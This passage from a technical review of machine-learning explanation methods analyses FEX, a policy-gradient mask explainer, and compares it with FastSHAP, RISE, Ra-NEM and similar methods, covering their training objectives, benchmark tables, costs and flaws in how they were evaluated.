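The first step on fresh samples is an ordinary policy gradient step because every ratio is still 1. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* that the later steps have a bias of at most a constant times the distance between the new and old parameters. In general, this bias arises because PPO ignores how earlier actions change later states, uses advantages computed for the old policy, and clips the ratios. In FEX, masks don't affect one another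 and their rewards don't depend on the policy, so only clipping can bias the average gradient.

It can do so substantially. Suppose fair coins produced the masks, and a step has since moved the inclusion probabilities to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Averaging over all eight masks, with the old average reward as the baseline, the gradients for the free parameters θ are:

| Gradient | A and B | C |
|---|---|---|
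| True gradient at the new probabilities | 0.041 | −0.026 |
| Old masks with ratios, no clipping | 0.041 | −0.026 |
| Old masks with ratios, clipped at ε = 0.2 | 0.002 | −0.002 |

Clipping removes the most informative mask, which keeps only A and B, because it has become 1.73 times as likely. It also removes all four masks with negative advantages, because each has become less than 0.8 times as likely. Only the three masks with a reward of 0.30 remain, so there is little to learn from until the next draw. The rule is meant to have this effect, and it does no lasting harm if new masks are drawn soon. Su and colleagues' bound on the clipping error grows in proportion to the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and it shrinks as the permitted range widens.

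With many features, clipping begins after very small changes in the probabilities, because the ratio for a mask is a product of one factor per feature. If 196 features each start with a probability of 0.5 and each probability moves by 0.01 in a random direction, about 47% of masks sampled from the old distribution have ratios outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. A value of ε that suits a robot with a few joints may therefore be too small for image masks.

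It is unclear from the algorithm how often clipping takes effect in FEX. Each inner step draws fresh masks from the current network and then updates it. If that update is a single gradient step, and the ratio compares the network with the version that drew the masks, every ratio is 1 and clipping never takes effect. FEX is then plain policy gradient with a learned baseline. Clipping can take effect if the network is updated several times on the same masks. The printed formula also averages over masks from the current policy while dividing by their probability under an older one, whereas PPO averages over samples from the older policy, which makes the ratio a valid correction.

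### The complete loss

Pan and colleagues add two more terms. One is an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. The other applies to predictors with several classes, for which the network outputs a separate list of inclusion probabilities per class. For each class, it averages the logarithms of the inclusion probabilities over the features, and a softmax turns these averages into shares that sum to 1. The penalty is the KL divergence from these shares to the predictor's class probabilities:

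L_kl = KL( softmax(average log λ for each class) ‖ f(x) ).

The signs in the published loss conflict. Pan and colleagues define L_ppo, the clipped objective, as something to maximise, but then add it with a plus sign to a loss that the algorithm minimises. Taken literally, training would look for the masks with the lowest output per feature. The other three terms have the right signs for minimisation, so this is almost certainly a misprint. A consistent version is to minimise

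L = −L_ppo − λ_en H(q) + λ_v L_v + λ_kl L_kl,

where the published weights are λ_en = 0.00001 for the entropy, λ_v = 0.5 for the value network and λ_kl = 1 for the class term. These weights have nothing to do with the inclusion probabilities, despite the shared letter. Schulman and colleagues combine the first three terms in the same way, with every sign reversed because they maximise.

The first term alone would drive each inclusion probability to 0 or 1. Whether the probabilities reach those values depends on how strongly the other terms counteract it. Pan and colleagues don't work this out, but it can be calculated from the published weights.

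With only the reward and the entropy bonus, the probabilities settle where Bian and colleagues' fixed-point condition holds, with λ_en as the temperature:

log[λ_i/(1 − λ_i)] = (1/λ_en) · ∂J/∂λ_i.

In the example, the slope for A at the best mask is 0.15, so the right-hand side is 15,000 and λ_A can't be distinguished from 1.

The bonus matters slightly more for images, at least at first. With half the patches kept and an output of 0.5, keeping a useless patch lowers the reward by only about 0.00005. The right-hand side is then about −5, which corresponds to an inclusion probability of 0.005. As the masks shrink, the output is divided among fewer patches, so keeping a useless patch lowers the reward more. With 20 patches kept and the same output, the right-hand side is about −125. The bonus therefore can't keep useless patches at moderate scores.

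The class term is much stronger. Its softmax makes each class's share proportional to the geometric mean of its inclusion probabilities. If the predictor gives "yes" probability 0.9 and "no" probability 0.1, the geometric mean for "yes" should be nine times the one for "no". A geometric mean falls towards zero if even one of its factors does, so if C were removed completely from the "yes" explanation, "yes" would lose its share unless the probabilities for "no" fell as well.

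To see how this affects one feature, let h be the rate at which the penalty falls as the average logarithm for the predicted class rises. Leaving out the tiny entropy bonus, the total gradient for the free parameter θ_i is

(1 − λ_i) · [ h/N + λ_i ∂J/∂λ_i ].

When h is positive, a feature that raises the reward still goes to 1. One that lowers it settles at

λ_i = h / (N · |∂J/∂λ_i|),

or at 1 if this number is larger than 1. The class term can thus produce graded scores, with lower values for features that reduce the reward more.

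Even a small mismatch can cancel the pressure to remove a useless patch. If the predicted class has a share of 0.89 instead of 0.90, h is about 0.01, and with 196 patches h/N is about 0.00005, which is enough when half the patches are kept. But the network can also correct the mismatch by lowering the inclusion probabilities for the other classes. On each input, the reward trains only the explanation for the predicted class, so nothing else on that input prevents this. As the shares approach the class probabilities, h approaches zero and the reward again pushes the scores towards 0 and 1.

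The class term gives the same push to all patches of a class that have equal inclusion probabilities. Within an image, it therefore mainly sets the general level of the scores, and the information about which patches matter has to come from the reward.

Training time and the network's flexibility also affect the scores. Pan and colleagues trained for a single pass through the data, so the probabilities may not have reached 0 or 1 by the end. Intermediate scores can also arise because the network's outputs for different images share the same weights, so training can't adjust them independently. A network that can't distinguish two images has to give them the same scores, but this alone doesn't make the scores intermediate, since the average of the two images' expected rewards is still linear in each λ_i.

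A trained score of 0.7 is the probability with which the network currently keeps the feature. It is not the feature's share of the output, nor the average under p, which the objective doesn't target. The score can change with the weight of the class term or the length of training, even when the predictor stays the same. Comparing features within an input is therefore safer than interpreting a score on its own, because the first training steps order features by φ_i and later steps favour those that add more than the average output per kept feature. These two orders can differ, most obviously for redundant features, which have equal φ_i even though the reward is higher when only one is kept.

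## What tests of trained mask explainers found (2025–2026)

Pan and colleagues tested FEX on two classifiers, one for photographs and one for film reviews. Most of their measures depend only on the order of the scores, which suits FEX because the ranking of its scores is more reliable than their sizes.

### Deletion curves and segmentation measures

The deletion curves for RISE tracked the probability of one class as pixels were removed. Pan and colleagues instead tracked accuracy on 5,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet as they removed patches, and computed two areas under the curve (AUC). For the positive AUC, they removed the highest-scoring patches first. A good ranking makes accuracy fall early, so lower is better. For the negative AUC, they removed the lowest-scoring patches first, so higher is better.

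In the three-feature example, removing A, then B, then C gives outputs of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.35. Removing C first, then B, then A gives 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.55. Ranking A first and C last therefore gives a positive area of 0.35 and a negative area of 0.55. Reversing the ranking swaps the two areas.

The other measures compare the scores with outlines of the object in 4,276 photographs from 445 categories:

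- Pixel accuracy is the share of the most important patches that fall on the object.
- Mean intersection over union (mIoU) uses the patches with above-average scores. It divides the area they share with the object by the area that either one covers.
- Mean average precision (mAP) treats the scores as guesses about which patches belong to the object and summarises how good the guesses are at every possible cut-off.

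An explanation scores higher on these three measures if it covers the object. If a classifier recognises ships by the water around them, a correct explanation will mark the water and score badly.

### FEX on photographs

The image classifier was a vision transformer (ViT), a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The explainer had the same architecture with extra output layers. Pan and colleagues trained one version of the explainer on all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and another on 50,000 of them, each for a single pass.

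| Method | Positive AUC (lower is better) | Negative AUC | Pixel accuracy | mAP | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEX, 1.3 million images | 0.322 | 0.730 | 0.817 | 0.894 | 0.659 |
| FEX, 50,000 images | 0.357 | 0.689 | 0.786 | 0.671 | 0.469 |
| FastSHAP, 50,000 images | 0.459 | 0.708 | 0.767 | 0.675 | 0.481 |
| AttLRP | 0.365 | 0.709 | 0.816 | 0.859 | 0.652 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.428 | 0.722 | 0.564 | 0.614 | 0.371 |
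| RISE, 100 masks | 0.504 | 0.723 | 0.502 | 0.528 | 0.302 |
| Random scores | 0.635 | 0.579 | 0.506 | 0.505 | 0.324 |

With the full training set, FEX leads on every measure, including against two methods not shown here, Grad-CAM and GradSHAP. The closest method is AttLRP, which traces relevance back through a transformer's attention layers and so needs access to the model's internals. FEX clearly beats it on positive AUC and mAP, but by only 0.001 on pixel accuracy and 0.007 on mIoU. The FEX figures are averages over three trained explainers, and Pan and colleagues don't report how much the three differed, so the smallest leads may not mean much.

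With 50,000 images, FEX beats FastSHAP easily on positive AUC and slightly on pixel accuracy, but loses on the other three measures. The two explainers also differ in architecture, because Pan and colleagues used a ViT for FEX and a U-Net, a convolutional network that outputs a 14-by-14 map, for FastSHAP. They also trained FEX with a U-Net, apparently on the full data, and it reached a positive AUC of 0.335, only 0.013 worse than with the ViT. The architecture therefore probably doesn't account for the whole gap of 0.102 between FEX and FastSHAP. Scarce data could still hurt a U-Net more than a ViT, and no published run compares the two methods with the same images and the same network.

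The test of RISE was unfair because Pan and colleagues allowed it 100 masks per image, while the RISE paper used 4,000 to 8,000. By the earlier estimates, the typical error with 100 masks is nearly four times the average score of a cell in RISE's grid, so noise would hide most of the signal. RISE's pixel accuracy was indeed no better than that of random scores.

The random scores also suggest a problem with the deletion tests. A random order is still random when reversed, so the positive and negative areas should be the same, but they are 0.635 and 0.579. With 5,000 images, chance can't explain a gap that large. The two tests probably differed in something besides the order of removal, so it is safer to compare methods within each column than across the two.

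### FEX on film reviews

For text, the classifier was the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Pan and colleagues trained the explainer for one pass over a set of full-length reviews. They then revealed the words of each review in order of attribution score and tracked the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. FEX did better than RISE, Grad-CAM, AttLRP and random scores, but the paper shows this only as a plot.

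They left out FastSHAP because text consists of discrete tokens. This reason is weak, because FastSHAP, like FEX, needs only the classifier's outputs on masked inputs. Discrete tokens are a good reason to omit Integrated Gradients, which needs points between two inputs.

### What each part of FEX contributes

Pan and colleagues also varied one part of FEX at a time:

| Version | Positive AUC (lower is better) | Negative AUC |
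|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.322 | 0.730 |
| One mask per trajectory instead of five | 0.338 | 0.698 |
| Ten masks per trajectory | 0.322 | 0.728 |
| 50,000 training images | 0.357 | 0.689 |
| U-Net explainer | 0.335 | 0.713 |
| Class term at half weight | 0.329 | 0.719 |
| No class term | 0.390 | 0.662 |

Removing the class term, the part of the loss that ties each class's average score to its predicted probability, harms the explainer more than removing 96% of the training images. Pan and colleagues say the term helps the explainer tell classes apart. In their example picture of a golden retriever and a Siamese cat, the explainer can separate the two animals only with the term.

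Another possible reason is that, without the class term, almost nothing stops the reward from pushing the inclusion probabilities to 0 or 1. Many patches would then have nearly equal scores, and a deletion test would remove them in an almost arbitrary order. The experiment doesn't distinguish the two explanations, though a histogram of the scores with and without the term would help. The results were still improving at the largest weight Pan and colleagues tried, so a larger one might work better.

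### Why a few masks per image are enough

Five masks give very little information about a single image. In the additive example with 196 patches, it took 195 masks for one image to bring the typical error of the policy gradient estimate down to the size of the gradient itself. With five masks, the error was about six times the gradient.

But the network can share what it learns across images. If 1,000 images all push its weights in the same direction, their 5,000 masks together reduce the error in the gradient estimate to about a fifth of the gradient's size. The gradients from real images only partly agree, but a network that has learned from many images of dogs that the face matters can apply this to a new one without testing any masks on it.

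Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, analyse this effect for networks that learn to predict attributions. Suppose we train a network g on noisy estimates y of the true scores a(x). If the estimates for each input average to the true scores, then

E[(g(x) − y)²] = E[(g(x) − a(x))²] + average variance of the noise.

The last term doesn't depend on the network, so the network that best fits the noisy estimates is also the one closest to the true scores. Noise only slows training. For a linear network, Covert and colleagues prove a bound on the excess error that grows with the noise and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training steps. But if the estimates have a bias of b(x), the network learns a(x) + b(x), and more data won't correct it.

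In one test, a network learned to predict Shapley values for photographs divided into 196 patches. Its training labels came from KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the outputs on random masks. The trained network was about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 masks per image, although its labels had used about a tenth as many. With the same amount of computation, the network had lower error than KernelSHAP on every data set tried, from 250 to 10,000 images. Labels from a biased estimator gave poor results, as the theory predicts.

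FEX learns from noisy gradients instead of noisy labels, but the same reasoning applies as long as the gradients are unbiased. It may also explain why ten masks were no better than five. The noise in a training step comes partly from the random masks and partly from the choice of images. Drawing more masks per image reduces only the first part, while adding images reduces both. So for a fixed number of predictor runs, it is better to use few masks on many images, if enough images are available.

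However, sharing can't correct FEX's objective. The reward is highest for a single mask, not for the averages FEX was meant to approximate, and a larger training set doesn't change that.

### When the training pays off

On one A100 graphics processor, FEX explained 1,000 images in 7.0 seconds and RISE in 260.2 seconds. Training on the 1.3 million images took about 5 hours, or 18,000 seconds. FEX saves 0.253 seconds per image, so it recovers the training time after about 71,000 images. The same calculation gives very different answers for other methods:

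| Alternative to FEX | Seconds per 1,000 images | Images before FEX has saved time |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 311.9 | 59,000 |
| RISE, 100 masks | 260.2 | 71,000 |
| AttLRP | 106.8 | 180,000 |
| Grad-CAM | 14.9 | 2.3 million |

With the 4,000 masks that the RISE paper used for one classifier, RISE would take 40 times as long as with 100 masks, and FEX would make up its training time after about 1,700 images. If training time is proportional to the number of images, training FEX on 50,000 images takes about 12 minutes, which it would make up after 2,700 images even against RISE with 100 masks. That version of FEX still beats RISE on every measure except negative AUC.

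FEX also used less memory, at 2.0 GB compared with 15.9 GB for RISE and 24.5 GB for Integrated Gradients. But the explainer has to be retrained whenever the classifier is updated, because it was trained to explain the old version.

### What FastSHAP learns from

Pan and colleagues mainly object that FastSHAP trains on "pseudo-labels from SHAP", which are approximate Shapley values, and that the quality of these labels limits its performance.

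That isn't how FastSHAP works. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network φ(x) to minimise the average of

( f(m) − f(empty) − Σ m_i φ_i(x) )²

over inputs and random masks, where f(empty) is the output with every feature removed. The only targets are the predictor's outputs on masked inputs, which FEX uses too. The method never computes a Shapley value for training. Instead it relies on a result from 1988. If the masks come from a particular distribution over sizes and the scores have to add up to f(full) − f(empty), the scores that minimise this error are exactly the Shapley values.

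In the three-feature example, this distribution gives equal probability to the six masks that keep one or two features. When the scores must add up to 0.8, the minimum is at 0.4, 0.4 and 0, the Shapley values found earlier. Without that constraint, every score is 0.08 lower, and the minimum is at 0.32, 0.32 and −0.08. For any predictor, removing the constraint shifts all the scores by an equal amount, because the mask distribution treats all features alike. Jethani and colleagues dropped the constraint in their image experiments. In theory this shifts all the scores for an image equally, so it shouldn't affect deletion tests, which use only the ranking.

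Alkhatib and Boström confirm this reading in *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data*. They propose changing FastSHAP to train on true Shapley values.

Pseudo-labels wouldn't necessarily limit a network's accuracy anyway. In experiments by Covert and colleagues, networks trained on noisy Shapley estimates became more accurate than the estimates themselves and, with equal computation, about as accurate as FastSHAP. Pan and colleagues' objection still holds in one respect, which is that FastSHAP aims at Shapley values and so can't suit a user who wants another kind of score.

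Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP against near-exact Shapley values, which they could compute for tables with 12 to 96 columns. Other estimators needed at least 200 runs of the model per prediction to match FastSHAP's accuracy. Pan and colleagues report no comparable test of FEX, although they could have computed their empirical attribution exactly for a table with 12 columns and compared it with the explainer's output.

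### Choosing words for a black-box text model

*Policy-based Word Subset Selection for Explaining Black-Box Language Models* (Hwang, Lee and Lee, ICTC 2025) presents a similar selector for text. It treats the classifier as a remote service that accepts only ordinary text. A frozen language model turns each word of a review into a list of numbers that reflects its context. A small network converts each list into the probability of keeping that word, and the method uses these probabilities to sample independently which words to keep. It replaces each removed word with a neutral word such as "the", so it doesn't need a special mask token.

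Hwang and colleagues train the small network with REINFORCE, using eight masks per review in each of 40 passes through the data. The loss is the classifier's error plus 0.00625 for each word kept. Unlike FEX's reward, this loss is nearly the same as the one Lei and colleagues used in 2016. The main difference is that Hwang and colleagues keep the classifier frozen.

They measured how well the classifier could still separate positive from negative film reviews when it saw only the selected words. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random positive review scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

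| Method | 5% of words | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues' selector | 0.761 | 0.805 | 0.816 |
| LTX | 0.550 | 0.605 | 0.655 |
| L2X | 0.506 | 0.596 | 0.628 |
| LIME | 0.501 | 0.506 | 0.518 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.416 | 0.470 | 0.471 |

The classifier reaches 0.942 with the full text. LTX and L2X are also trained selectors, but they use the classifier's gradients, which a remote service wouldn't provide. The policy-gradient selector beat both without using those gradients.

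However, the comparison favours the new selector, because its training objective uses the true label of each review and the test measures agreement with the true labels. LIME and KernelSHAP explain the classifier's own output, whether it is right or wrong. On the 14% of reviews that the classifier gets wrong, the new selector learns to select words that would have led to the right answer, which is useful for classification but doesn't explain the mistake. The data set also marks the passages that people found convincing, but none of the measures in the comparison use them.

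A review in which 95% of the words are "the" is hard to call natural, although Hwang and colleagues argue that replacing words with "the" keeps the input natural. When the selector keeps 5% of the words, its AUROC is 0.761 but its accuracy is only 56.7%, which suggests that the replacements push most reviews towards the same label. The classifier still ranks the reviews fairly well, but its usual threshold now separates them poorly.

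### Soft masks on DNA sequences

Other recent mask networks are trained with ordinary gradients. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier that assigns DNA sequences to groups of organisms. Its mask network gives each token, a run of six DNA letters, a value between 0 and 1. The method multiplies the token's internal representation by this value, so the whole calculation stays differentiable.

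The loss rewards a correct classification from the masked sequence and an uncertain one from the complement, which contains the parts the mask hides. Two more terms limit the mask's size and favour unbroken stretches.

The results show how much a soft mask can differ from a mask of zeros and ones. The percentages are accuracies averaged equally over the groups:

| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom (4 groups) | Genus (1,878 groups) |
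|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 71.7% |
| Soft mask | 98.4% | 69.9% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 40.9% |
| Complement of the rounded mask | 44.9% | 4.9% |

Rounding sets about a third of the tokens to zero. The soft mask had only scaled these tokens down, and the classifier evidently still used them. The soft mask therefore makes the classifier seem to need less of the input than it does. Policy gradient avoids this problem because the predictor receives only features that are fully present or fully removed.

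The rounded mask still holds far more information than its complement, partly because it keeps 67% of the tokens and the complement keeps 33%. A comparison with random masks of the same sizes would show how much of the difference comes from size.

The network took 15 hours and 40 minutes to train and then processed 103,638 sequences in 20 minutes. LIME needed 26 seconds for each sequence at each level of classification, so the network takes less total time than LIME after about 2,200 explanations.

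### Training on the deletion curve itself

If deletion and insertion curves are the accepted test, a network can also train on them directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, did this with a method called Ra-NEM. The insertion curve adds features in order of score and records the model's output after each one. The area under it is the average output over all sizes k of a mask that keeps the k highest-scoring features. One can therefore estimate the area by choosing k at random, which leads to this training step:

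1. Add Gumbel noise to the scores, so that the ranking varies between draws.
2. Choose k at random and keep the k features with the highest totals.
3. Fill the rest with zeros, a blurred copy of the image or random noise, and run the frozen model.
4. Raise the output by gradient descent on the negative output, treating each mask value as a sigmoid of its score when computing derivatives.

The model receives a mask of zeros and ones, as in policy gradient, but the update uses the model's derivatives. Step 4 ignores the rounding, so the gradient is biased. But the method needs no penalty or fixed mask size, because every size counts equally. This also avoids FEX's tendency to favor a single best mask, since a feature's place in the ranking matters at every k.

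Møller and colleagues trained on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested on 1,000 others. Their score is the insertion area minus the deletion area:

| Classifier | Ra-NEM | RISE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.531 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.440 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.522 |

Ra-NEM came first on three classifiers and fifth on VGG16. A network that optimises the test measure can still do worse than RISE, which uses random masks, because the network has to predict a ranking for an image it has never seen, while RISE queries the classifier about that image. Five further training runs on ResNet50 scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the main results but above RISE.

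The number of masks had a similar effect as in FEX. The score on ResNet50 rose from 0.520 with one value of k per image to 0.560 with two, 0.596 with four, 0.607 with six and 0.617 with eight. The last two gains were smaller than the variation between runs, and going from six values to eight raised the training time from 700 to 967 seconds.

Ra-NEM makes up for its training time after far fewer images than FEX. Training it for the ViT took 913 seconds, about as long as RISE took to explain 81 images at 11.3 seconds each. Most of the difference from FEX's 71,000 images comes from the slower setting used for RISE and Ra-NEM's much smaller training set.

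### When the test resembles the training

When a test masks inputs the same way a method's training did, the method may score well partly because it was trained on that kind of masking. Ra-NEM makes this problem explicit, and it affects nearly all these comparisons.

Jethani and colleagues' results isolate this effect. They ran KernelSHAP twice on the same images, once filling removed patches with zeros and once using a surrogate, a copy of the classifier trained to handle missing patches. The test used another model trained on masked images, much like EVAL-X. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, switching from zeros to the surrogate improved the deletion area from 0.64 to 0.54 and the insertion area from 0.78 to 0.86. The estimator was the same, so the gain came from removing features in a way that matched the test. FastSHAP, which was also trained with the surrogate, had the same advantage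 over the methods that didn't use one.

The choice of filler in a test can reverse the ranking of methods. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scored regions of time series, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and measured the rank correlation between the regions' scores and the change in output when each region was removed. Its own method fills a removed region with a plausible signal from a generator. On artificial data, when the test also used the generator as filler, this method's correlation was 0.87 and those of the twelve other methods were between −0.40 and −0.11. With a neutral filler, its correlation was −0.18 and the others were between 0.08 and 0.57. Menadjiev and colleagues call this "teaching-to-the-test".

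Their heartbeat figures don't support their further claim that the method wins on real data under the other methods' filler. With the generator, it scored 0.83 and the other methods scored at most 0.66, but with the neutral filler, eight of the twelve other methods beat its 0.37. A version trained with FastSHAP's objective explained heartbeats about a thousand times faster, but the score with the generator fell from 0.87 to 0.56.

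Optimising one curve can also make another worse. TRACE, the search method of Gu and colleagues, looks for regions that give a high output on their own, which is what an insertion curve measures. Starting a greedy ranking of image regions from TRACE's mask raised the insertion area for a ResNet-101 from 0.841 to 0.848, but it also raised the deletion area, where lower is better, from 0.130 to 0.142. On a CLIP image model, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685 and deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072.

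A mask explainer can sometimes score well without training on the fillers used in the test. Møller and colleagues trained versions of Ra-NEM for ConvNeXt with a single filler each. The version trained only on random noise scored 0.465 on the standard test, which uses zeros for deletion and a blur for insertion, while the version trained on all three fillers scored 0.468. At least for ConvNeXt, what the noise-trained network learned about the classifier carried over to fillers it wasn't trained on.

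FEX needs the same experiment because its reward comes from images with removed patches set to zero, and its deletion test appears to remove patches the same way. The frozen classifier may respond erratically to these unfamiliar images, and the explainer could have learned to exploit this. However, FEX's clearest lead is on the positive test, which removes the important patches first. This counts against that concern, because the reward depends on the output when those patches stay, which is closest to the negative test. The segmentation results don't depend on a filler, but they measure how well the explanation matches the object, not the classifier's reasoning.

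All these FEX figures come from Pan and colleagues' own experiments. Møller and colleagues, Gu and colleagues, and Menadjiev and colleagues do not include FEX in their comparisons.

A common check on explanations is to replace the classifier's weights with random numbers and see whether the explanations change. This works poorly for trained explainers. FEX's explainer receives only the image, so its output would stay the same until someone retrained it, even if it had explained the original classifier perfectly. Ra-NEM passed the check, with an average correlation of 0.05 between the explanations before and after, but its network takes the classifier's internal signals as input, so its explanations would change whether or not they were any good. A fairer check would train a second explainer on a classifier known to rely on something else, such as a coloured mark in the corner of each image,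 and see whether the explainer finds the mark.
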